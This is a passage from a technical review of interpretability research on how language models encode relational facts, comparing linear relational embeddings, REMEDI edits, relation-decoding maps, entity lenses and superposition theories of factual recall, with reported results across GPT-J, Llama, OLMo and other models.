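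The trained classifier also did worse than the LRC at editing, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that a direction suited to detecting a concept isn't always the best for changing it. In GPT-J, Chanin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods at classification, but the LRC was clearly better at editing.

Low rank helped here too, and Llama 2 results were best when about 200 of 4,096 singular values were kept. Edits worked best with vectors from earlier layers, while classification improved up to layer 19 of 32. REMEDI showed a similar pattern on CounterFact.

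When Chanin and colleagues estimated W and b from a single example, they were surprised that the vector for France worked much better if the example was a city in another country. Classification accuracy was .69 in that case and .31 if the example was also in France. They suspect that using a different object has a regularising effect, but the formula suggests another possible reason. With one example, b equals o₁ − Ws₁, where s₁ and o₁ are that example's states. If o₁ is also a state for "France", o − b is close to Ws₁, and the vector becomes little more than a filtered copy of one French city's state. It would then contain that city's peculiarities but no information about how France differs from other countries.

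An LRC requires at least one training example for each object, so it can't represent a country that isn't in the training data. Chanin and colleagues left out some relations, including countries' capitals, where Hernandez and colleagues' edits had been among the most successful.

### How LRE edits differ from REMEDI's

REMEDI and LRE editing both add a vector to the state at an entity's name. REMEDI computes this vector from a description such as "plays the oboe". An LRE edit requires an output state for "oboe", which Hernandez and colleagues take from another entity, such as an oboist whose instrument the model already predicts correctly. A description can also express a property that no familiar entity has, or one that fits no relation with an existing LRE.

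An LRE covers only one relation, whereas REMEDI's map covers a whole dataset. A user who wants to edit both Davis's instrument and his birthplace therefore needs two LREs, each estimated in advance.

In return, each LRE needs only eight subjects, compared with REMEDI's 5,000 training examples, and faithfulness and causality level off after about five for most relations. Fitting an LRE does not require gradient descent, but computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass for each entry of the state, or 4,096 passes per example in GPT-J. The user also has to search for a good layer and rank.

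REMEDI's vector doesn't adapt to the entity's old attribute, but an LRE edit subtracts W†o, which comes from the model's output for that particular person. The edit removes more when the state favours the old object more strongly.

REMEDI's matrix is trained to make edits succeed, while an LRE's W is computed from the model's own derivatives on ordinary prompts. An LRE edit with the same success rate is therefore better evidence about directions the model already uses, although its extra length, layer and rank are still tuned to the outcome. Hernandez and colleagues didn't compare the two methods on the same facts, and such a comparison would need the same measure of success for both.

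## Whether relation maps encode relations or shared properties

Hernandez and colleagues fitted a separate LRE for each of their 47 relations and tested it only on that relation's own subjects. A map that takes "Rome" to "Italy" could encode the relation between a city and its country, or it could pick out the country associated with any subject, including a landmark or a dish. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), argue that most of the maps pick out shared properties like this rather than specific relations. If so, an edit meant to change one fact about Rome may also change other facts about it.

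### Applying one relation's map to another

Their method, cross-evaluation, fits a map to one relation and applies it to the subjects of another. For example, it feeds the states of personal names into the map for cities and their countries, then checks whether the output is the country each name comes from. Every pair of relations gets a score:

F(j, l) = share of relation l's subjects for which relation j's map outputs the right object

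The 47 relations give 2,209 scores, 47 of which compare a relation with itself. If each map encoded only its own relation, the other 2,162 scores would be close to zero.

In GPT-J, most maps worked best on their own relation, but several pairings of a map with a different relation also scored above .7. The maps for gender stereotypes about occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics worked on one another's subjects. Some overlaps had little to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter also did well on superlatives, probably because a superlative often begins with the same token as its adjective and only the first token counts toward the score.

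Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations, many chosen to share a property. High scores now formed blocks. One block contained relations whose answer is a country, such as the country of a landmark or of a language. Another contained antonyms of adjectives, nouns and other kinds of word. In an "identity" block, the map only has to copy part of the subject, such as "Intel" from "Intel Core i7" when the relation is the chip's maker. A map for chips and their makers also worked for theorems and the mathematicians they are named after. Scores between blocks with no common property were zero. Llama 3.1 8B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX showed the same block structure, though the paper shows those results only as heat maps.

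From this, Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract properties, such as "the country of X" for many kinds of X. But two of their groups didn't form as they expected. The gender maps split into one block for roles, such as occupations, and another for the names of actors, athletes and authors. The age relations, which included young animals and the ages at which famous people died, had nothing in common with one another. A shared concept such as "the gender of X" is evidently not enough for maps to transfer. They seem to transfer when the answers come from the same set of words and the model encodes those answers similarly for both kinds of subject.

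### How much of the overlap could be guessing

The three maps for gender stereotypes scored around .65 on one another's subjects. A map that always output "man" would also score .65 if 65% of the correct answers were "man". Christ and colleagues use such a majority baseline elsewhere, but not for cross-evaluation. The samples are also small, with 19 occupations, 30 characteristics and 38 degrees. Random guessing between two equally likely answers would get at least 20 of the 30 characteristics right about one time in 20. So a score of .65 shows that a map applied to another map's subjects outputs words for gender, but it is weak evidence that the map picks the right word for each subject.

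A map's score can be uninformative even on its own relation. Rohweder and colleagues found that the map for the gender of first names in OLMo 3 matched the model's answer only 53% of the time, although they tested very few names.

Two relations can share answers by coincidence. The original dataset has 18 countries that appear under both "capital" and "largest city", and in nine of them the capital is the largest city. A perfect map for capitals would score .50 on largest cities for these countries even if it encoded only capitals.

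The country block is better evidence. The 27 cities in the original dataset lie in about 20 countries, so a map that always gave the same country would rarely be right.

These scores can't be compared directly with those of Hernandez and colleagues, because Christ and colleagues score against the true object instead of GPT-J's own answer. If their test includes facts that GPT-J gets wrong, a map that copied GPT-J perfectly would lose points for GPT-J's mistakes. Their version of the original method averaged .41. Its formula also leaves out the scaling factor β, so the most comparable original figure is .43, for β = 1.

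### Swapping the matrix and keeping the constant

Cross-evaluation moves the matrix W and the constant term b together, so it can't show which of them two relations share. Rohweder and colleagues separated W from b in OLMo 3 7B. They took pairs of relations with the same subjects, such as a country's capital and its largest city, and combined the constant term of one relation with the matrix of the other. For that pair, they used the 22 countries from their harder test of the capitals map, whose capitals are not their largest cities. They also tried a matrix estimated from the prompt "[name] is known for", which mentions neither relation.

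The table gives the number of right answers.

| Relation | Subjects | Own matrix | Matrix of the paired relation | Matrix from "is known for" | Constant term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

When the constant term for capitals was combined with the matrix for largest cities, the map still produced 12 capitals. The constant term apparently determines which relation the map computes, while the matrix supplies information about the particular country. The map needs both, since the constant term alone produced no capitals.

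This supports Christ and colleagues' view of the matrices, because the matrices can be swapped between related relations with little loss of accuracy. But it also shows that a complete map can be more specific than "a city of X", since its constant term distinguishes the capital from the largest city. Swapping also has limits, because a matrix estimated from a prompt about currencies preserved only six capitals and five largest cities.

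Four relations are a small sample, and the unmodified maps for countries were right only about half the time. The father and mother relations would have been a stronger test, because they share 748 subjects and have the same kind of answer. Rohweder and colleagues couldn't use them because their maps almost never produced the right name.

### Word forms, where the matrix can work alone

For relations between word forms, W can encode the relation by itself, which is why Xia and Kalita could drop the constant term there with little loss. The most convincing evidence comes from plurals, where W alone produced the correct full word in all 42 cases counted. The published examples include irregular forms such as "women". Since there was no constant term to indicate that a plural was wanted, the matrix must have encoded it.

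The results for other word forms are less clear. For nouns ending in "-ness", the top prediction was the full noun in 7 cases, only the stem in 35, and something else in 6. If the model splits "righteousness" into "righteous" and "ness", a map that repeats "righteous" gets the first token right. Some of W's high faithfulness on word forms may therefore come from copying, as in Christ and colleagues' identity block.

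Xia and Kalita also tested an early Llama model in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, W alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the colours of things, W alone scored 19%, the full map scored 70%, and adding only the constant term to the subject's state scored 45%. Most things have one of a few common colours, so a constant that makes colour words more likely can produce many correct answers.

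### Compressing many maps into one network

If relations share so much, storing a separate matrix for each is wasteful. The 47 matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million entries between them. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a set of smaller arrays that produce any relation's map when multiplied together. The simpler of their two designs works as follows:

- A shared matrix reduces the subject's 4,096 numbers to a short list, for example 50.
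- A second matrix turns an embedding of the relation's text into a few weights, for example 8.
- The weights blend 8 shared tables, each 50 by 50, into one table for this relation, which transforms the subject's 50 numbers.
- A third matrix expands the result to 4,096 numbers, from which the model predicts a word.

With these sizes, the network has 4,096 × (50 + 8 + 50) + 8 × 50 × 50 = 462,368 parameters. Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored well above the separate matrices, which scored .41.

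That comparison favors the network, however. Christ and colleagues trained it to output the true objects rather than compressing the original matrices, and they measured compression on the facts it had been trained on, while each original map came from only eight examples. On new subjects from the 79 relations, the network averaged .42, compared with .30 for always giving a relation's most common answer. It beat that baseline in 49 relations, equalled it in 8 and fell below it in 22.

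A fairer comparison uses separate low-rank matrices trained the same way. Even at rank two, 47 of them need about 770,000 parameters. The shared network did better than these for its size, so the relations have something in common that separate maps can't exploit.

It's less clear that shared properties explain why the original 47 relations compressed well, since most of them scored close to zero on one another. Christ and colleagues take this as a sign of some further common structure. Many relation maps may use the same small part of a subject's state, which would fit the success of Rohweder and colleagues' "is known for" matrix with athletes.

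### Producing a map for an unseen relation

The network takes an embedding of the relation as input, so it can also produce a map for a relation outside its training data. Among the LRE studies, this comes closest to how REMEDI turns a description into an edit, but the network outputs a whole map instead of one vector.

Christ and colleagues withheld 20 of the 79 relations from training. The generated maps beat the majority baseline for 15 of them, and beat a map estimated directly from the model for 12. But they worked only when the training data contained a relation so similar that its own map would have worked too. The network had learned to select a suitable existing map, and it failed on relations that needed a new one. Adding non-linear layers to process the relation's embedding did not help much.

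The results were very different for arithmetic, where the relations were 25 additions and 25 subtractions, such as "plus 6" and "minus 3". The generated maps averaged .96 on relations withheld from training and .992 on those used in training. The network could not have done this by memorising one answer per number, because 13 leads to 19 under "plus 6" and to 10 under "minus 3". When Christ and colleagues replaced the relation embeddings with random vectors, the network still memorised its training examples but did far worse on new ones.

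Arithmetic relations are ordered and closely spaced, so the training data will usually include a neighbor of "plus 7" ("plus 6" or "plus 8"), and often both. These neighbors could be enough to predict the map for "plus 7", because in Paccanaro and Hinton's circle of digits, averaging the rotations for adding 6 and adding 8 gives the rotation for adding 7, apart from a change in length. No comparable relation lies halfway between "capital of" and "chief executive of". Christ and colleagues suggest that wider transfer would need both a denser sample of relations and maps that are themselves arranged linearly. They have not shown that the maps for ordinary relations are arranged this way.

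### What an edit to one relation may change

An LRE edit adds Δs = W†(o′ − o) to the subject's state. The constant term has cancelled out of this formula, although in Rohweder and colleagues' experiment it was the part that distinguished capitals from largest cities. Suppose that W₁ belongs to capitals and W₂ to largest cities. The edit for capitals then changes the predicted output for largest cities by

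βW₂Δs = βW₂W₁†(o′ − o)

If W₂, the map for largest cities, is close to W₁, the map for capitals, the two maps produce about the same change. An edit that makes Montreal the capital of Canada could then also make the model more likely to name Montreal as Canada's largest city.

This prediction could fail because two matrices can give the same answers without having similar inverses, and the model's real layers are not linear. None of the LRE studies tested it directly. Hernandez and colleagues checked for side effects only informally, and neither Christ and colleagues nor Xia and Kalita made any edits.

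The closest evidence comes from edits that replace part of a city's hidden state with the corresponding part of another city's. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained these edits on Llama 2 7B to change one attribute at a time. One edit to a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Training the edits to leave other attributes alone reduced such effects considerably, but it could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods they tried had trouble with the same pairs. Sun and colleagues later found that HyperDAS, applied to Llama 3 8B, selected nearly the same subspace for latitude and longitude.

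Language and continent, however, could be separated, so an edit does not have to change everything connected with a place. Side effects also depend on the layer. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, edits to a city's country left its other attributes unchanged about 50% of the time at layer 8 and 80% at layer 16. An edit early enough to override an old fact may therefore be more likely to disturb related facts.

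Some of these effects may be desirable, since a city that moves to another country will often have a different language. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch on synthetic networks of relational facts formed a common structure for their relations, and that an edit to one fact then spread correctly to its reverse and to the facts that depended on it. Edits to models without that structure led to contradictions. Models trained on ordinary text may behave differently.

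Benchmarks for weight edits check a subject's other relations but don't sort them by shared property. On RippleEdits' relation specificity criterion, Park and Jo report scores of .41 to .65 for edited Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and *SUIT* reports .60 for AlphaEdit and .22 for MEMIT. A direct test of the property reading would change a landmark's country with LRE edits, then ask the model about the landmark's continent, its local language and the year it was built. If the maps extract shared properties, the answers about continent and language should change much more often than the answer about the year.

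## Why some facts can be read linearly and others cannot

Shared properties help explain why one map can work for several relations, but not why the maps for fathers and CEOs hardly work. In OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness is 87.5% for countries' capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers. Some researchers attribute the difference to the training data or to what is prominent in the entity's representation. Others suspect the method used to estimate the maps.

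### How often a fact appears in the training data

In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues compared LREs with the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. LREs are more faithful when subjects and objects often appear together in that data, according to Rohweder and colleagues' summary of the result. The success of LRE edits also depended on frequency, with the average causality score exceeding .9 for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together at least about 1,100 times in GPT-J's data, 2,000 times in OLMo 7B's and 4,400 times in OLMo 1B's. Some relations below these thresholds also had good LREs, so high frequency isn't strictly required.

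The relationship between frequency and LRE quality held throughout training, so frequency isn't just a proxy for how capable the model has become. But LRE quality also rose with the model's accuracy on the relation. Repetition might therefore make the encoding linear directly, or it might help the model learn the fact better, which in turn makes the encoding linear.

Rohweder and colleagues counted documents in the training data of OLMo 3 7B and measured the rank correlation between these counts and faithfulness across 28 relations. Rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the relations in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Faithfulness had a correlation of .46 with the number of documents that mention both the subject and the object, .57 with the number of all documents that mention the object, and only .14 with the number that mention the subject.

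A common object such as "basketball" will appear alongside many subjects, so some of the apparent effect of co-occurrence may come from the object's frequency. The co-occurrence counts are also rough, because they include documents where the two names are far apart and miss mentions that use alternative names.

### What an entity is known for

Rohweder and colleagues propose that an LRE works when the answer is already prominent in the entity's representation, before the prompt has named any relation. To measure this, they adapted the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Unlike an LRE, this lens averages over prompts of many kinds. It has one matrix for each layer ℓ:

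J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, ℓ)

The derivative measures how a small change to the state at position t affects the last-layer state at position t′, which is either t or a later position. To read a state, a researcher multiplies it by J(ℓ) and uses the model to convert the result into scores for words.

Averaging over many contexts should remove the effects of any particular prompt and leave the words that a state tends to promote in general. The basic lens covers only single-token concepts, and the results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The lens still works in earlier layers than the logit lens, an older method that decodes a state as if it came from the last layer.

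Rohweder and colleagues restricted the average to entities of one type in the prompt "[name] is known for". For a country with state s, they take eight other countries with states sᵢ and compute

entity lens = mean Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The subtraction removes what the countries have in common. Suppose Russia's representation promotes "Europe" by 5 points and "vodka" by 3, while the other countries' representations promote "Europe" by 5 and "vodka" by 0. The difference is 0 for "Europe" and 3 for "vodka".

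For each relation, they recorded the model's answers to ordinary prompts and looked up where those answers fell in the lens's ranking of the vocabulary. The lens itself uses no relation prompts or objects, so they needed the relation only to identify the answers. The median rank was about 7 for a country's capital, 5,100 for a person's father and 32,000 for a company's CEO. Relations whose answers ranked nearer the top tended to have more faithful LREs, with a rank correlation of .74.

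Two alternative explanations did not account for this correlation. The number of subjects that share an object was only weakly related to faithfulness (.36), and when Rohweder and colleagues controlled for it, the original correlation rose slightly to .76. The model's general likelihood of producing the answer token did not predict faithfulness. The result also did not depend on any one type of entity, since leaving out each type in turn gave correlations between .70 and .80.

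The lens and the LRE use nearly the same calculation, so if averaged derivatives approximate the model badly for people's names, both methods will fail on fathers, whether or not fathers are prominent in the representation. A separate experiment avoids this problem because it uses no derivatives. Rohweder and colleagues had the model generate text after "[name] is best known for" and a similar opening, then checked whether the text mentioned the right object. It mentioned the country for 96% of cities, the capital for 29% of countries, and the father for 11% of people. Across the 14 relations in this test, the published figures give a rank correlation of about .70 between these percentages and LRE faithfulness, so the link between prominence and faithfulness doesn't depend on the lens.

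### How robust the entity lens is

The choice of comparison entities can change the lens's output considerably. For 61 French speakers, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 when the eight comparison people spoke other languages, but 665 when all eight spoke French, because the subtraction had removed the answer. Similarly, Chanin and colleagues found that a vector for France worked poorly when its single training example was also a French city. The reverse held for people who spoke other languages, for whom French speakers made the best comparison group, so no single group can suit every relation.

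A second version of the lens avoids this problem by computing mean Jᵢs without the subtraction. The table gives the rank correlation with LRE faithfulness for both versions and for the logit lens.

| Model | Entity lens | Entity lens without subtraction | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | .74 | .77 | .21 |
| GPT-J | .43 | .42 | .47 |
| Mistral 7B | .66 | .67 | .66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .69 | .69 | .47 |
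| Qwen3 8B | .66 | .62 | .79 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | .55 | .57 | .34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | .50 | .51 | −.20 |

Both versions predict faithfulness to some extent in every model, but the result is most favourable in OLMo. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, the simpler logit lens does better. The results also depend on the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation rose from .34 to .66 when Rohweder and colleagues inserted a line break before the name, which moved it away from the first position in the text, where the model forms unusually large states.

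Even in OLMo, the correlation depends on details of scoring. Without the correction for the space before presidents' birth and election years, the overall correlation would have been .42 instead of .74. Rohweder and colleagues also scored every subject in the dataset, including the eight in the prompt's examples and the eight used to fit the LRE. For capitals, those 16 subjects make up two thirds of the 24 countries, so the high score is weak evidence of generalisation.

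### Where prominence fails as an explanation

Some LREs are more faithful than the lens predicts because their relations have few possible answers. For example, the dataset has 189 landmarks per continent, and a map can pick the right continent even when a landmark isn't known for its continent. The gender of first names is another exception, although its faithfulness is close to chance.

Universities are an exception for a different reason. Many of their names share the first token "University". In 6 of the dataset's 47 relations, more than a quarter of the objects share a first token with another object.

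The LREs for fathers, mothers and CEOs are less faithful than the lens predicts. Almost every subject in these relations has a different object, so the map must distinguish among hundreds of objects. A moderately prominent answer may be enough to pick out one of five sports but not one of 968 fathers.

The lens also poorly predicts which facts within a relation an LRE will get right. When Rohweder and colleagues compared ranks for individual facts, the median correlation was only .24, and for universities it was −.40. One problem is that the model may associate a name in the dataset with someone or something else. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. For the star rho01 Cnc, it gave "machining", apparently because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. An edit to such a name could fail because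 the representation is of the wrong entity, even if the model encodes the relation linearly.

### Storing several attributes in one vector

Prominence describes which answers stand out in a representation, but not how one vector can hold so many attributes. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a transformer can store facts as a superposition, meaning a sum of vectors for the subject's attributes. They consider N subjects and R relations, with each relation matching subjects to answers at random. A one-layer transformer can recall all N × R facts if its vectors have

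d = 6R log N + 1

entries. In the construction behind this proof, a subject's vector has one block for each relation, and the block contains a code for the answer. An MLP then acts as a selector, keeping the block that the relation asks for and setting the others to zero.

Suppose Miles Davis's vector is (1, 0 | 0, 1), where the first block encodes "trumpet" and the second encodes "Alton", his birthplace. When the prompt is about his instrument, the relation adds 0 to each number in the first block and −10 to each number in the second, giving (1, 0 | −10, −9). The MLP replaces negative numbers with zero, leaving (1, 0 | 0, 0), from which the model can output "trumpet".

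The vectors can be short because the number of codes grows exponentially with their length. Going from 4,096 subjects to about 17 million only doubles the number of entries each vector needs. Every subject still needs its own vector, so the total storage is not small. The construction puts the facts into the subjects' vectors and leaves the MLP with a general task. In the rival associative-memory theory, the weights store the links between particular subjects and answers, so the number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of facts.

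### Testing the selector on new facts

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether ordinary training would produce this arrangement. With 128 entries per vector, the models memorised up to 16 relations perfectly. For each relation, a separate linear map could read the answers from the subjects' vectors, including subjects it had not been fitted on. In a control experiment that kept the subjects' vectors at their random starting values, the models needed 512 entries per vector to memorise 16 relations, and linear maps could not read the answers from the vectors.

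To test whether the MLP had become a general selector, the researchers froze it and gave every subject new random facts. They joined the linear maps for all relations into one matrix, W, and used its pseudoinverse to compute a new vector for each subject:

s = (codes for the new answers) · W†

This is the shortest vector from which the maps would read all the new answers. The frozen model got many of the new facts right, which it should not have done if its MLP had memorised the original ones. The control model's accuracy was near chance. The trained MLP had evidently learned to extract whatever answer the subject's vector contained.

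They also changed one fact at a time by inverting a single relation's map, much as an LRE edit does. To score these edits, they multiplied the share that changed the intended answer by the share of other answers that stayed the same, then took the square root. An edit that always succeeded but changed half of the subject's other answers would score √(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71. Scores were high in every model with enough capacity, and highest when they discarded the smallest singular values, as Hernandez and colleagues had done for LRE edits.

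When the vectors were too short, the attributes interfered with one another. With 48-entry vectors and 16 relations, accuracy fell to 59%, and 84% of the errors gave the right subject's answer to a different relation. Random errors would do so less than 1% of the time. When the model erred, the right answer had a median rank of 3 among 4,096, so the model had usually retained some information about it.

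### Probes on trained language models

Random facts in a one-layer model are far simpler than the knowledge of a language model, so Ravfogel and colleagues fitted affine probes to five language models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3 14B. They trained the probes to map the state at an entity's last token to the vector that the model uses to score the first token of the answer. Claude compiled most of the data, which covered 4,610 entities and 42 relations. They tested each probe on entities outside its training set.

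Each probe's score is its mean reciprocal rank, which counts a correct answer ranked first as 1, second as 1/2 and fourth as 1/4, so these three answers would average .58. At the best layer, the score was .69 for people, .58 for companies, .56 for buildings, .55 for programming languages and .44 for films. The best layer was usually between 50% and 80% of the way through the model. For people, the score was only .44 before the first layer, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early and middle layers add facts to an entity's state.

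These results do not show that every relation is linear. The relations for people were gender, religion, occupation, main language, and the century, city and country of birth. They did not include father or mother, the relations on which LREs fail most clearly. The relations for films scored lowest. They included director, screenwriter and lead actor, which have many more possible answers than gender or century of birth.

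Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test in three models on T-REx, a dataset built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, to check that Claude's data had not caused the result. The probes ranked the correct first token highest 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. This confirms that much of the information is readable. But the researchers acknowledge that the evidence that a model uses it through a general selector comes only from the one-layer experiments.

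### Linearity that the Jacobian method misses

Valer and colleagues, whose probe succeeded on some relations where LREs failed, trained it on the model's own probabilities. If p is the model's probability for each answer when it sees both a sentence and a question, the probe computes its own probabilities q from the state h that the sentence alone produces:

q = softmax(Wh + b)

Training minimises the KL divergence between p and q, so the probe has to match the model's confidence as well as its top answer. If the model gives "past" 60% and "present" 40%, a probe that gives "past" 99% gets the top answer right but still has a large loss.

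At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the probe's F1 scores were above .90 for tense and truthfulness. The two models differed more on other questions, such as identifying the language of a sentence, where the probe scored .98 on Llama but .62 on Gemma. Gemma's own answers to this question were also much less accurate than Llama's.

A high score can also be trivial. Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence when asked whether it was subjective, so a probe could match them with b alone. Llama's answers varied more, and the probe still reproduced them with an F1 score of .88, even though they were slightly less accurate than always choosing the more common label. The score measures how well the probe reproduces the model's answers, not whether they are correct, so a model can encode its mistakes linearly too.

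The results depended on layer and wording, which a single LRE score for a relation does not show. In Llama, language and tense could be read from early layers, while subjectivity and truthfulness were clearest in the middle ones. Asking about language in Italian instead of English lowered the probe's score by about 7 points in Llama, and asking in Italian or Spanish lowered it by about 12 points in Gemma. Changing the answer options for truthfulness from "True" and "False" to "Yes" and "No" or "Valid" and "Invalid" had little effect in Llama but a substantial effect in Gemma.

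The choice of method can also make a relation look more linear than it is. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that linear maps fitted relations between word forms with zero error in three models, including the recent ModernBERT. The maps fitted relations of meaning and fact less well, with an average error above 1 for parts and wholes. But as with REMEDI's map, a perfect fit to the training pairs is weak evidence of linearity, because a large matrix can fit many arbitrary pairs exactly if each word has only one partner. A car has many parts, so a map that gives one output per word cannot fit them all, however the model encodes them.

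### Models with the same outputs

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if one model has certain kinds of linearity in its last layer, every model with exactly the same output probabilities has them too. Under those conditions, these kinds of linearity cannot be an accident of how one model arranges its vectors, even if linearity in general varies with the model and the method.

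A language model's score for a word y after a text x is the dot product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the last-layer state and g(y) is the vector for the word. A second model can use different vectors and still produce the same scores. For example, if M is an invertible matrix, the second model could use

f̃(x) = M⁻¹f(x) and g̃(y) = Mᵀg(y)

M cancels out of the dot product. Now suppose that the first model encodes the relation "plays the" linearly, so that f("Miles Davis plays the") = A·f("Miles Davis") + a. Multiplying both sides by M⁻¹ gives

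f̃("Miles Davis plays the") = M⁻¹AM·f̃("Miles Davis") + M⁻¹a

This is still an affine map, with a different matrix and constant. Marconato and colleagues show that models with identical outputs must be related in essentially this way, at least in the parts of their states that affect the scores. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily between models, so the theorem requires that the linear relation not depend on those parts.

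The result does not explain why the capital relation is more linear than the father relation. It also does not cover two real models that answer the same questions correctly but assign different probabilities. It applies to the last layer, while REMEDI and LRE edits change earlier layers. Two models with identical outputs could still have very different middle-layer states at "Miles Davis", so an edit to those states that works in one model might fail in the other.

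### What the explanations predict about edits

The frequency and prominence explanations are compatible, because text that repeatedly mentions an entity with an attribute probably makes that attribute prominent. The superposition theory adds an explanation of how the representation could hold both prominent and obscure attributes. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that superposition is also compatible with associative memory, since early and middle layers may retrieve facts from their weights and add them to the entity's state, from which later layers select one.

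But the explanations have different implications for the facts on which LREs fail. Ravfogel and colleagues' small models stored arbitrary facts, and linear maps could read them all when the vectors were long enough. By this theory, a linear map should read a person's father as well as a country's capital if the model stores both in the entity's state. If prominence is the cause, the father may be represented too weakly in that state for an affine map to recover. If the Jacobian is a poor estimate, the father may be linearly readable even though the LRE fails to recover it.

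Training a probe on hundreds of people and their fathers, then inverting it to make edits, would help separate these possibilities. In GPT-J, LRE edits to fathers succeeded 28% of the time. A much higher rate with the trained probe would point to a problem with LRE's estimate. If the probe read fathers accurately but its edits still failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a concept is often not the best for changing it.

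Across whole relations, prominence seems to predict both edit success and faithfulness. Capitals, sports, instruments, occupations, CEOs and fathers rank in the same order by lens score in OLMo as by LRE edit success in GPT-J, except that CEOs and fathers swap places. This is only suggestive, since it compares six relations across two models. Because the correlations for individual facts are low, the lens score for one musician would be a poor guide to whether an edit to that musician will work.

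The frequency thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found are similarly limited because they apply to a relation's real facts, whereas an edit usually creates a pair that is rare or absent in the training data, such as Miles Davis and the guitar. The edit can still succeed if the model has learned how to represent guitarists from text about other musicians. The average frequency of the relation's facts may therefore matter more than the frequency of the new pair.

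The superposition theory also predicts that an edit can change one attribute without affecting the others if each has its own part of the vector. Marconato and colleagues derive a similar result for the last layer, where, under further conditions, a linear relation can allow an edit to change the answer to one question without changing the answers to others. The errors Ravfogel and colleagues report suggest that when the vector is too crowded for each attribute to have its own part, an edit will disturb other facts about the same entity.

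In real models, crowding is probably not the only cause of such effects. Ravfogel and colleagues drew the facts for each relation independently, so a subject's country gave no information about its language. They expect vectors learned from real text to reflect regularities between relations instead of storing each fact separately. A model that represents country and language along overlapping directions would save space, but editing a city's country would then also tend to change its language, as Huang and colleagues found in Llama 2.
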